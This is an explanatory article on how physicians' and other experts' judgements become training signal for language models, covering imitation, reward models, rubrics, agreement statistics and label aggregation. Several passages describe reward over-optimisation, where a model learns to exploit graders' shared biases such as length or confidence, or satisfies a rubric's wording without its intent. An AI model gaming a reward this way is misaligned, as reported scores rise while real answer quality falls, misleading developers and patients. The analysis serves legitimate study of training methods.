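# Human Expert Judgement as a Training Signal for AI Systems

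## How expert judgements are turned into training signal

Companies that build AI systems pay physicians, lawyers, scientists and other professionals to write answers to questions in their field and to compare and grade a model's answers. The companies then train models on the results. The experts' judgements serve as a *training signal*, which is information used during training about which outputs are better. *Expert* here means someone with recognised training or practice in a field other than machine learning.

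A large language model first learns from a vast body of writing to predict the next piece of text. At that stage, it may continue a question with stray web text instead of answering it. Developers then make it useful through a set of methods called *post-training*. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check much of the model's work by matching an answer or running the code. Nobody can write such a check for a discharge letter or a legal brief, so people have to judge the work. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) relied on about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They chose the contractors with a screening test for sensitivity to harmful content and to the preferences of different groups, not for professional knowledge. By February 2026, one intermediary, Mercor, was working with tens of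 thousands of experts in subjects including medicine, law and wine, according to Gold's CNN report, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*.

How well this training works depends on how good the judgements are. Experts disagree with one another, and even when they agree, they can be wrong. On some questions, nobody can check whether they are right.

### The physician writes an answer

Alice Chiao, an emergency physician whom Gold interviewed, works with models on questions such as whether a child with a cough or a fever should see a doctor. In an invented example, a parent types, "My baby has had a fever since last night. Does she need to see a doctor?" The parent has left out the baby's age, which matters more than anything in the message because doctors want to see a feverish baby under three months old the same day.

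A physician writes the reply she would want the parent to read. She asks how old the baby is, explains why that matters, and lists the signs that call for an ambulance. The developer adds her reply to thousands of others and trains the model to imitate them. The software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts the model so that the token the physician actually wrote becomes more probable. In symbols, training minimises

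$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the parent's question and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the physician's reply. Engineers call this supervised fine-tuning.

Imitation gives every token equal weight. "How old is she?" counts no more than an expression of sympathy of the same length, although a doctor would forgive a response that left out the sympathy but not one that failed to ask about age. The training data also contain no bad answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that imitation gives the model a specific response to learn, whereas preference-based methods work on whole responses and also show it what to avoid.

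Imitation has done poorly in two small tests on medical questions. Both used HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations for which physicians wrote grading criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 3,500 of the conversations for training and another 1,000 for testing. A model that copied expert answers scored 20.4% on the test, and one that learned from the physicians' criteria, by a method described below, scored 34.8%. The comparison somewhat favours the second model because it trained on the same kind of criteria that the test applies. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a pilot for a larger project, training a model on 9,000 answers that GPT-5.1 wrote with access to the physicians' criteria and an ideal answer. The model's score rose from 41.3% to about 52% on the training questions but showed no lasting gain on 2,000 unseen questions.

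Those models had 7 billion and 4 billion parameters, very small by current standards, and developers still use imitation as an opening stage, chiefly to teach a model the form of a helpful answer. But models may also have less left to learn from answers that experts write. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians with unlimited time and internet access wrote replies to health questions, and a separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies higher. OpenAI was testing its own product, but if the result holds up, physicians may help such a model more by critiquing its answers than by writing answers for it to imitate.

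### She compares two answers

The physician then sees two replies from the model. Reply A is brief and includes a question about the baby's age. Reply B is longer and kinder and gives good advice about fluids, but it leaves out that question. She picks A. Her choice records that she prefers A to B, but not why or by how much.

Developers use such choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes a question and a reply and returns a single number. Ouyang and colleagues tied the numbers to the choices through a simple rule, in which the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers one reply to the other:

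$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Suppose the reward model initially gives reply A a score of 0.4 and reply B a score of 1.4, perhaps because longer replies have tended to win. These scores imply a 27% chance that the physician picks A. She did pick A, so training raises A's score and lowers B's. To collect more comparisons in each sitting, Ouyang and colleagues had people rank between four and nine replies at once; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

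The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every reply's score would change nothing. A score by itself therefore has no clinical meaning. A reply can be preferred in every comparison and still be unsafe if the other replies were worse.

The reward model then replaces the physician as the judge of replies. The language model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a *reinforcement learning* algorithm (one that learns by trial and reward) makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this stage, Ouyang and colleagues used prompts from 31,000 user requests, with no human labels. Because the reward model only estimates what people would prefer, they also subtracted a penalty that grew as the model's wording drifted from that of the imitation-trained version. Lambert calls the signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns of over-optimisation,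 in which the score keeps rising after the replies have stopped improving. A newer technique, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the same human choices between paired replies.

### She grades a third against a rubric

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, often weighted. For the feverish baby, the physician might write this one:

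| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Asks the baby's age, or explains that a fever under three months needs same-day care | 5 |
| Names signs that call for emergency help | 4 |
| Gives correct advice on fluids | 2 |
| Uses plain language | 1 |

A third reply from the model meets every criterion except the first. It earns 7 of 12 points, or 0.58. Gunjal and colleagues use exactly this sum as a reward:

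$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it does not. Giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark produced better results than the fixed sum, but without showing how the grader reached that mark.

The grader in these experiments was another AI model. Gunjal and colleagues drew 16 replies to every question, so one pass through their 20,000 medical questions would produce 320,000 replies, too many for a panel of doctors to grade. The algorithm then raises the probability of replies that score above the average for their group of 16. At this scale, the physician contributes the list of criteria. Her own grades are still useful for testing whether the AI grader applies the list as she would, since differences between them are a real source of error. Lyu and colleagues checked their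 grader on 11,446 individual criteria against GPT-4.1, itself a stand-in for a doctor, and the two models agreed in 87.6% of cases.

That project used expert judgement at two points. First, three physicians compared the replies in each of 7,034 pairs, and the majority decided which was better. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric to fit the majority's choice, one physician proposed corrections, and a second had to agree before the rubric was used. On the hardest part of HealthBench, the trained model's score rose from 5.2% to 22.9%. With the uncorrected drafts it reached 21.2%, so the corrections added little on this measure. But the drafts were already based on the physicians' choices, so the experiment is not evidence that physicians were unnecessary. Gunjal and colleagues also found that rubrics an AI model wrote from a reference answer trained a model about as well as rubrics written by physicians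 (35.9% against 34.8%). The score fell to 32.0% when the AI model had no reference answer.

Rubrics and comparisons do not catch the same faults. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) found that models met 87.5% to 100% of the criteria for format and style, but only 28.5% to 44.8% of those for reasoning and safety. The paper suggests that a doctor who merely compared the documents would have found them all fluent and plausible and missed what was absent, but it did not test this. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods in law, and comparisons did better. Claude Opus 4.6 produced work at three intended levels of quality on 30 legal tasks, and practising lawyers both compared the results and scored them against rubrics. The comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended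 order, where 1 is the exact order and 0 is no relation. The rubric scores had a correlation of 0.150 and took more than twice as long.

That gap is striking, but it depends on the particular rubrics, which came with the tasks, and on a quality ladder that the researchers made by varying their instructions to the model. Lawyers may see quality in a document that nobody thought to list, while a rubric may be well suited to catching a missing question about a baby's age. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, add a risk specific to rubrics. Because the criteria are ordinary sentences, a model can learn to satisfy their wording without doing what their author meant.

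Expert judgements recorded in one form can be converted into another. For example, if reply A meets the criterion about age and reply B fails it, the two can be used as a comparison for DPO. Outsiders often cannot tell which form was used to train a commercial model. When OpenAI (2026) announced its healthcare products in January, it stated that feedback from more than 260 physicians had "directly informed model training" but did not give the method.

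### Agreeing and being right

Suppose a second physician grades the third reply and also gives it 7 out of 12. This shows only that two people gave the same grade. The developer may now call the grades reliable, and a reader will probably take that to mean they are correct.

*Reliability* is how consistently judgements of the same item agree, between experts or for one expert on two occasions. *Validity* is how closely judgements match the truth they are meant to capture. If every physician on the panel learned the same outdated rule about infant fever, their grades could agree perfectly and still be wrong. Yang and colleagues make the same point about lawyers' assessments, which may agree because the assessors all respond to surface features, such as length, that are only loosely related to quality.

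The distinction rests on two kinds of error. The physician might overlook the line in which a reply asks about age and grade it too low, or miss a mistake in another reply and grade it too high. This is *random error*, which differs from judgement to judgement and cancels out as a developer pools independent judgements. *Systematic error* is error that judges share or repeat. Suppose physicians' grades for a reply have a standard deviation of 1 point on a five-point scale, and its confident tone leads all of them to overrate it by half a point. Averaging 25 independent grades reduces the standard deviation of the average to 0.2 points, but the average remains biased upwards by half a point.

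In the legal experiment, a single comparison by a lawyer matched the intended order only 66.9% of the time, where guessing would match it about half the time. Yet when the comparisons for each task were combined, they put the work in very nearly the intended order. Combining many unreliable judgements can produce a reliable ranking, provided that their errors are independent.

Random mistakes in expert judgements weaken the training signal, but a model can learn a mistake that experts share, because reinforcement learning favours whatever earns reward. If doctors reward answers for sounding confident, for example, the model will learn to sound confident. Irving and Askell (2019) warned in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a system trained on human answers "might have no notion of truth separate from what answers humans say are best".

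### Measuring agreement

A developer can measure reliability without knowing which judgements are correct, which is one reason people report it much more readily than validity. The obvious measure is the percentage of cases in which two experts agree, but this is misleading when most answers pass.

Two doctors each grade the same 100 replies as pass or fail:

| | Doctor B passes | Doctor B fails | Total |
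|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor A passes** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Doctor A fails** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 replies. But each of them passes 80% of everything, and two people who did that at random, without reading a word, would often coincide. Both would pass a reply 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, for a chance agreement of 68%. *Kappa* gives the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

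$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table shows where the two doctors disagreed. Doctor A failed 20 replies, the ones developers would least want a model to learn from, and Doctor B failed only 10 of them.

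The effect gets stronger as failures get rarer. If the doctors both passed the same 90 of 100 replies and each failed a different 5 of the other 10, they would agree 90% of the time, but kappa would be slightly below zero. If each doctor instead passed half the replies and they agreed on 80%, kappa would be 0.60. Kappa thus depends on the mix of cases as well as on the judges, so comparing kappas from two datasets with very different pass rates can also mislead.

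For grades on a scale, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation* (ICC). When several doctors grade a batch of replies, the grades vary partly because some replies are better than others, and partly because some doctors are stricter or grade inconsistently. The ICC is the share of the total variation that comes from real differences between the replies. An ICC of 1 means that a grade depends only on the reply, and 0 means that it carries no information about which reply is better. Like kappa, the ICC depends on the material being graded. If all the replies are about equally good, it will be low even for doctors whose grades never differ by more than half a point. Some versions of the ICC count it as disagreement when one doctor is always a point harsher than another, and others ignore it, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which version it is.

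### What can stand as ground truth

Validity is harder to measure because the judgement has to be compared with something. The *ground truth* is the correct answer, whether or not anyone can observe it. Researchers usually have to use a procedure in its place, called a *reference standard*. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (Mermel, 2021) points out that AI researchers commonly use "ground truth" for what medicine calls the reference standard, the best available way of establishing whether a patient has a condition. Using "ground truth" this way hides how much the procedures differ. Four things can serve as the reference standard.

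**A later outcome.** The physician judged that the baby could safely stay at home, and a week later the hospital's records show whether the baby was admitted. That record doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the reply, but it is an imperfect measure of the reply's quality. A baby can get worse even after sound advice, and a parent who takes the advice changes what happens next. Outcomes are an even weaker guide in law, where a strong brief can lose on bad facts or before an unsympathetic judge. Yang and colleagues therefore reject judging briefs by which side won.

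Some expert judgements can be checked with an independent test. A laboratory can culture a baby's urine and find an infection, a pathologist can examine a lump that a radiologist called harmless, and a chemist can run the reaction whose yield a colleague predicted. The result comes soon and doesn't depend on the judgement being checked. Where a computer can run the test, as with a sum or a piece of code, the result can serve directly as the reward. Gunjal and colleagues note that this is their rubric formula with a single criterion. Tests are narrow, however. A urine culture shows whether the baby has an infection, but not whether the reply was clear to a frightened parent.

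One way to set a label is to combine several experts' judgements. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and Shetty, 2021) compared individual readings, majority votes and panel discussion as ways of labelling 1,100 chest X-rays, each of which six radiologists had read separately. Combining readings reduces random error but keeps any mistakes the radiologists share. It is also circular if the system being tested contributes to the label. The commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises a test of commercial AI software on images of cats and dogs, in which the "correct" reading was the median opinion of the radiologists and the software itself.

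Some expert judgements can't be checked against anything but other judgements. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists graded 360 AI replies to messages about mental health. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the customary minimum of 0.40. Grading similar replies can lower this measure, but that alone would not explain the result, because some of the psychiatrists were consistently harsher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each described a coherent way of practising: one put safety first, another focused on keeping the patient engaged, and a third attended to culture. No objective test can settle which of them was right about a reply to a suicidal person, and averaging their grades produces one that none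 of them would defend. Mercor had a similar but less serious problem when it hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon to write rubrics for humour and found that people differ about what is funny.

Even here a judgement can be mistaken in some sense. Irving and Askell suggest treating as correct the answer a person would give if they had all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time, and had their biases pointed out to them. Nobody can observe that answer, but by this standard a psychiatrist could say, on reflection, that she had graded badly.

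The reply about the baby falls under several of these headings. A culture can show whether she has an infection, the three-month rule rests largely on medical consensus, and good doctors may disagree about whether the tone was right. When the physician chooses reply A, that single choice combines all of these judgements. A rubric at least separates them, so a developer can check the item about age against a guideline and treat the item about tone as an opinion.

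## What statistical theory says about learning from fallible experts

If one physician may misjudge a reply, a developer can ask several and go with the majority. The oldest mathematical argument for doing so comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785 as a theory of how often groups reach the right decision. Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether a reply about a feverish baby is safe to send, and suppose that each physician answers correctly 75% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

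$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 = 0.84$$

If physicians answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 75% of the time, a majority of five is right 90% of the time, and a majority of eleven is right 97% of the time. With enough physicians, the majority is almost never wrong. But if each physician were right only 25% of the time, a majority of five would be right only 10% of the time.

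Professions may well be wrong more often than right on particular kinds of question, though few are overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of jurors facing an honest-seeming witness who is lying. On such questions, adding people makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

### A mistake the whole profession shares

Even when physicians grade alone and never confer, their errors aren't independent, because people who have never met can be misled by the same things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even shared surroundings such as noise or heat. For physicians, the obvious common cause is training.

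Suppose physicians are still right 75% of the time overall, but the whole profession has learned the same wrong rule for a tenth of the items, so everyone gets those wrong. On the rest, each physician is right 83% of the time, and the errors are independent.

| Physicians asked | Majority right, all errors independent | Majority right, shared mistake on a tenth of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
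| 3 | 84% | 83% |
| 5 | 90% | 87% |
| 11 | 97% | 90% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90% |

Accuracy cannot pass 90%, and going from eleven physicians to eleven thousand would add less than half a percentage point. With three physicians, the usual labelling panel size in the studies described so far, the two columns are almost the same, so a small pilot would give little sign of the ceiling.

Agreement rates would not reveal the shared mistake either. Two physicians whose errors are independent agree on 62.5% of the items, whereas two who share the mistake agree on 75%, because they always agree when both follow the wrong rule. A developer who chose the panel with the higher agreement would therefore choose the one that shares the mistake.

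Statisticians have a formula for how much information correlated judges provide. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to AI models acting as judges. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In their main test, five models, each prompted in two different ways, served as ten judges. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5. However large $n$ becomes, the result can't exceed $1/\rho$, so at that correlation an unlimited supply of judges would be worth fewer than five. The formula describes how steady the judges' average error rate is. It does not predict how often a majority will be right, as Hossain and colleagues warn.

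They also found that better judges shared more of their errors. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The experiment did not establish why, but one possibility is that skilled judges no longer make careless mistakes, so most of their remaining errors come from cases that mislead everybody. If the same is true of human experts, a developer who recruits a more distinguished panel will get better judgements but less benefit from pooling them. The study included no human experts, however, so its numbers should not be applied to them.

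### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A majority vote also gives every expert the same weight. Suppose one physician is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to ignore the two weaker physicians.

If the experts' accuracies are known and their errors are independent, the best rule is a weighted vote in which an expert who is right with probability $p$ has a weight of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The stronger physician's vote then counts for 2.2 and each of the other two for 0.4, so they can't outvote her. But a developer who is collecting labels because there is no answer key doesn't know anyone's accuracy.

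Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate it from the disagreements alone. They were interested in patient records, where the "true" response to a question may never become available. Suppose physicians A, B and C each grade the same 100 replies as pass or fail:

| Who disagreed | Number of replies |
|---|---|
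| Nobody | 45 |
| A, against B and C | 13 |
| B, against A and C | 21 |
| C, against A and B | 21 |

The calculation goes in a loop.

1. Guess the labels. The majority grade will do as a start.
2. Estimate each physician's error rate against the guess. A matches it on 87 replies, and B and C match it on 79 each.
3. Use those rates to weigh the votes again. On the 13 replies where A stood alone, the odds that she was right are $\frac{0.87}{0.13} \times \left(\frac{0.21}{0.79}\right)^2 = 0.47$, or a probability of 32%. The majority's label survives, but the calculation now treats it as 68% likely instead of certain.
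4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with these probabilities in place of the guessed labels. A's estimated accuracy is now 85%, and that of B and C falls to 74%. The probability that A was right on the 13 replies rises to 41%.

The probability that A is right on the 13 replies where B and C both opposed her passes one half in the seventh round and settles at 62%. Those labels therefore switch to her side. The estimated accuracies are 90% for A and 70% for B and C. The evidence for A comes from the other replies, where B and C contradicted each other 42 times and A agreed with one of them each time. If the estimates are correct, 90% of all the labels are now right, up from 87%. The gain is modest, and the procedure, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", takes a fair amount of arithmetic.

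The example assumes that half the replies deserve to pass and that each physician has a single accuracy. The full method estimates how common each true grade is and gives each physician a table of error rates, one row for each true grade. A lenient physician who passes nearly everything will then have little influence when she passes a reply and a good deal when she fails one. In symbols, the probability that the true grade of a reply is $k$ is proportional to

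$$\pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of replies whose true grade is $k$, and $\theta_{j,k,y_j}$ is the probability that physician $j$ gives the grade $y_j$ to such a reply. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use the same calculation on comparisons, with three possible "grades": the first reply is better, the second is better, or they are tied.

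Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) apply the method to ratings by anaesthetists and dentists in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*. They note that with small datasets it often estimates an implausible error rate of exactly zero, which they avoid by starting from a weak assumption that raters are right about 60% of the time. The method has to assume that experts are right more often than not, because the votes would fit equally well if every label were reversed and every accuracy of 90% became 10%. It also requires several experts to judge the same items, and developers who want to save money may send each item to only one.

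### When the majority is correlated

The formula multiplies the experts' contributions together, which is valid only if their errors are independent given the true grade. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies this independence as the model's key assumption.

Suppose A is right 90% of the time and B and C 70% of the time, as before, but B and C trained under the same consultant and now always give the same grade. A agrees with them on 66 replies out of 100. B and C always form the majority, so their grades become the initial guess. Step 2 then estimates their accuracy at 100% and A's at 66%, which ranks the most accurate physician last. Further rounds change nothing, and the final labels are right 70% of the time.

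Adding more experts does not necessarily make their combined judgement more accurate. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) proved that a method which assumes the judges err independently can keep making errors at a constant rate however many judges are added, even if every judge is better than chance. In their example, translated here into grades, the judges vote almost unanimously on a good reply, usually to pass it but sometimes to fail it. On a bad reply they are divided, with a slight majority for a fail. A near-unanimous vote to fail is therefore evidence that the reply is good, but a method that assumes independence treats it as overwhelming evidence that the reply is bad. A rule based on the size of the majority, regardless of its direction, makes almost no errors once there are enough judges.

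A real panel is unlikely to behave exactly like this, but correlations between votes do carry usable information. Balasubramanian and colleagues combined the votes of six AI models to identify relevant passages. A method that estimated the correlations was 90% accurate, compared with 82% for a weighted vote that ignored them. Accuracy was 79% and 72%, respectively, on toxic comments, and 68% and 61% on faulty summaries.

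This works only if a shared error leaves some trace in the pattern of votes. If the whole profession follows an outdated rule, the error won't show. To find such errors, a developer needs some items whose answers come from a source other than the experts' votes. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to measure how much judges' mistakes overlap. For replies about infant fever, the set could contain cases where a laboratory culture has already settled the diagnosis.

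### When a minority knows better

A mistake is often common but not universal. Some physicians may have read the new guideline on infant fever, but the majority who haven't will outvote them. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) devised a way to find the informed minority. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

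Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect to be outnumbered because they can see why others would be fooled. The average predicted share of "yes" votes is therefore higher than the actual share, which makes the correct answer, "no", the surprisingly popular one.

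The same could happen with the guideline. Suppose 60% of physicians say a baby can wait until tomorrow, and they expect 90% of their colleagues to say so. The other 40%, who have read the new guideline, say she must be seen today, but they expect 75% of their colleagues to say she can wait. The average prediction for "wait" is 84%, but only 60% choose it, so the method selects "today".

An example with two possible worlds shows why this should work. In one, Philadelphia is the capital and 90% of people say yes; in the other it is not, and 60% still say yes. The majority says yes in both. But people who are unsure which world they live in will predict that between 60% and 90% say yes, so in the world where the answer is no, fewer people say yes than predicted.

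Asking people how confident they are cannot replace asking them to predict how others will answer. Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions with opposite correct answers on which ideally rational people would give the same votes with the same confidence, so no formula that uses only votes and confidence could produce the correct answer to both.

Across 490 questions, the surprisingly popular method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The questions included 80 images of skin lesions, which dermatologists classified as benign or malignant, and the prices of 90 works of art. The art prices show how voting can magnify a shared bias. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. All the professionals knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote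 counts that shared knowledge once per person. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to classify a work as high-priced from 50% to about 25%.

The method also beat a majority vote on the skin lesions, but that test used only 80 images. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues, studies with 50 questions and 30 respondents detected the method's advantage only 40% of the time.

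The theory assumes that respondents have a fair idea of how the vote would split if either answer were true, which physicians may not have for an unusual case. A surprisingly popular answer can also be wrong. If 10% of psychiatrists hold a discredited theory and their colleagues expect only 5% to hold it, the theory is surprisingly popular and the method will select it. If nobody has read the new guideline, there is no informed minority to find. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the method can at best extract the answer that fits the evidence people have, which may be misleading.

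This method works on a single question, whereas Dawid and Skene's method needs many questions to estimate anyone's error rate. A developer could therefore use it for a few important disputes, such as what a rubric should require for infant fever, without asking graders for a prediction with every grade.

### What errors do to a reward model

So far the aim has been to recover a correct label, but most reward models learn from comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between two scores into a probability of preference. Random and systematic errors affect it quite differently.

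Suppose physicians would prefer reply A to reply B 90% of the time if they were paying attention, but in a random 20% of cases they click the wrong button. They now appear to prefer A

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

or 74% of the time. A still wins. In fact, the better reply remains ahead as long as fewer than half the choices are flipped. What changes is the gap between the scores, which is $\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} = 2.2$ points without the errors and $\ln\frac{0.74}{0.26} = 1.0$ with them. The developer also needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons to distinguish A's lead from a coin toss with the same confidence.

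Random error shrinks large gaps proportionally more than small ones. With 20% of the choices flipped, no reply can appear to win more than 80% of the time, so no measured gap between two replies can exceed 1.4 points. A 60% preference becomes 56%, which leaves more than half of the original gap, but a 99% preference becomes 79%, which leaves less than a third. The largest gaps often separate a good reply from a dangerous one, so random error most weakens the distinctions that physicians find easiest to make.

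Still, a developer can reduce this damage by collecting more comparisons or by estimating how often people choose the wrong reply by mistake. A bias that experts share is harder to correct. Suppose physicians' choices reflect the quality of a reply plus a bonus of one point for every 100 words, because a longer reply looks more thorough. The reward model will learn the sum of the two. More comparisons will make its estimate of that sum more precise, but the choices alone cannot separate quality from length. Using DPO instead of a reward model does not help, because DPO learns from the same choices.

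Training then makes matters worse, because the language model does not draw replies at random from those that the physicians compared. It moves towards whatever earns the highest score. Here is an invented case in which a reply about infant fever is at its best at 400 words:

| Length of reply | True quality | Length bonus | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 400 words | 4 | 4 | 8 |
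| 600 words | 3 | 6 | 9 |

As length increases from 200 to 400 words, reward and quality rise together, so anyone watching the reward would conclude that training is going well. From 400 to 600 words, the reward keeps rising while quality falls back to where it started. This is the over-optimisation that Lambert warns about. The physicians' bias is the same throughout, but it does little harm while real improvements are still possible. Once those run out, the bias becomes the main source of further reward.

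Random errors can also cause trouble here, because a reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons will overrate some kinds of reply by accident, and reinforcement learning will then make those replies more common. These errors shrink as the developer collects more comparisons, but the length bonus does not. To remove it, the developer must suspect that it exists and could then, for example, ask physicians to compare replies of equal length. The penalty that Ouyang and colleagues imposed for drifting from the imitation-trained model can also prevent the worst of the damage, but it restrains good changes as well as bad ones.

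### Keeping the distribution of answers

All these methods end with one label or score for each item, which discards information about how divided the experts were. Huang and colleagues point out that standard DPO treats a reply that won by three votes to two exactly like one that won by five to none. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap should be much smaller in the first case than in the second. If the developer keeps all five votes, training on the divided pair aims at a 60% preference, which corresponds to a gap of 0.4 points between the two replies' scores. If the developer records only the winner, training keeps pushing the scores further apart, as it would for a unanimous vote.

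Huang and colleagues respond by giving less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. The correction is fairly gentle, since even an evenly split pair keeps at least half the maximum weight. A more direct solution is to use the distribution of answers as the label and train a model to predict, for example, that 60% of experts would prefer A.

Recording how experts disagree can be useful even when there is a correct answer. Suppose seven physicians say that a baby can stay at home and three say that she needs to be seen today. A majority label of "stay at home" leaves out the three dissents. If missing a serious infection is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, a doctor should see her whenever the chance that she needs it exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. The three dissents are therefore relevant to the advice, although they don't establish a 30% chance of serious illness, because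 the physicians' errors may be correlated.

Some researchers go further and argue that disagreement is often not error. Aroyo and Welty argued this in 2015 in their work on CrowdTruth, an approach to annotation. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) describes CrowdTruth as treating ambiguity and disagreement as possible differences of interpretation. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) lists Uma and colleagues (2021), Plank (2022), and Davani and colleagues (2022) among those who have since studied disagreement in language tasks as worth preserving. Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict each annotator's label separately instead of the majority's. Another approach, jury learning, lets the developer choose which mix of annotators the model should represent when it is used.

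*REALM* also models each annotator separately, but for the opposite purpose. It assumes that there is one correct label and that an annotator either matches the model's prediction or guesses at random. The probability that annotator $i$ gives label $y$ is

$$\beta_i P(y) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

where $P(y)$ is the model's own probability for that label, $K$ is the number of possible labels and $\beta_i$ is the annotator's expertise, which the model estimates as it trains. This is a sensible way of discounting a careless annotator. But suppose the annotator is a careful psychiatrist whose school of practice is in the minority on the panel. Her labels will fit the model's predictions badly, so her estimated expertise will be low and the model will largely ignore her. The formula cannot distinguish her from someone who clicks at random.

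Keeping every answer has the reverse problem, because it preserves mistakes along with considered disagreement. If 20% of physicians prefer reply B, they may have a good reason, or they may have misread the question. Asking the same physicians again would help, because those who misread it will often change their answer, while those with a considered view should stick to it. Collecting a distribution of answers also costs more, since each item needs several experts.

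Modelling each expert separately is also difficult. Lin and colleagues tried to make a small language model reproduce nine computing experts' scores for business proposals. Without any examples, the model matched one expert's exact score 34% of the time and another's 2%. Adding each expert's written description of their criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine, compared with giving the model only their professional background. The experts wrote these descriptions after scoring, so they may have been rationalising. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that asking experts to write a rubric will capture their standards.

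### When an average means nothing

If one physician rates a reply 1 out of 5 and another rates it 5, whether 3 is a good summary depends on why they differ. If both were estimating the same thing, such as the proportion of the medical facts that are correct, and each made a large random error, 3 is the best estimate available. If one rated the reply for safety and the other for warmth, the average is meaningless because it measures neither. Adding more physicians of each kind would make the average more precise but would not fix this problem.

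Condorcet's argument does not apply to such a case because it requires a correct answer that exists before anyone votes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an ambiguous question has an ambiguous standard of correctness. "Which reply is better?" is such a question. Developers can sometimes fix this by asking about safety and warmth separately, since physicians who seemed to disagree may well agree on each.

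Pairwise comparisons can also hide disagreement among experts. If half the physicians prefer reply A 90% of the time and the other half prefer reply B 90% of the time, A wins 50% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the two replies equal scores, as it would if every physician were indifferent. With three replies, a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This happens when three equal groups of physicians rank the replies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each majority is two to one, and no set of scores can represent all three preferences.

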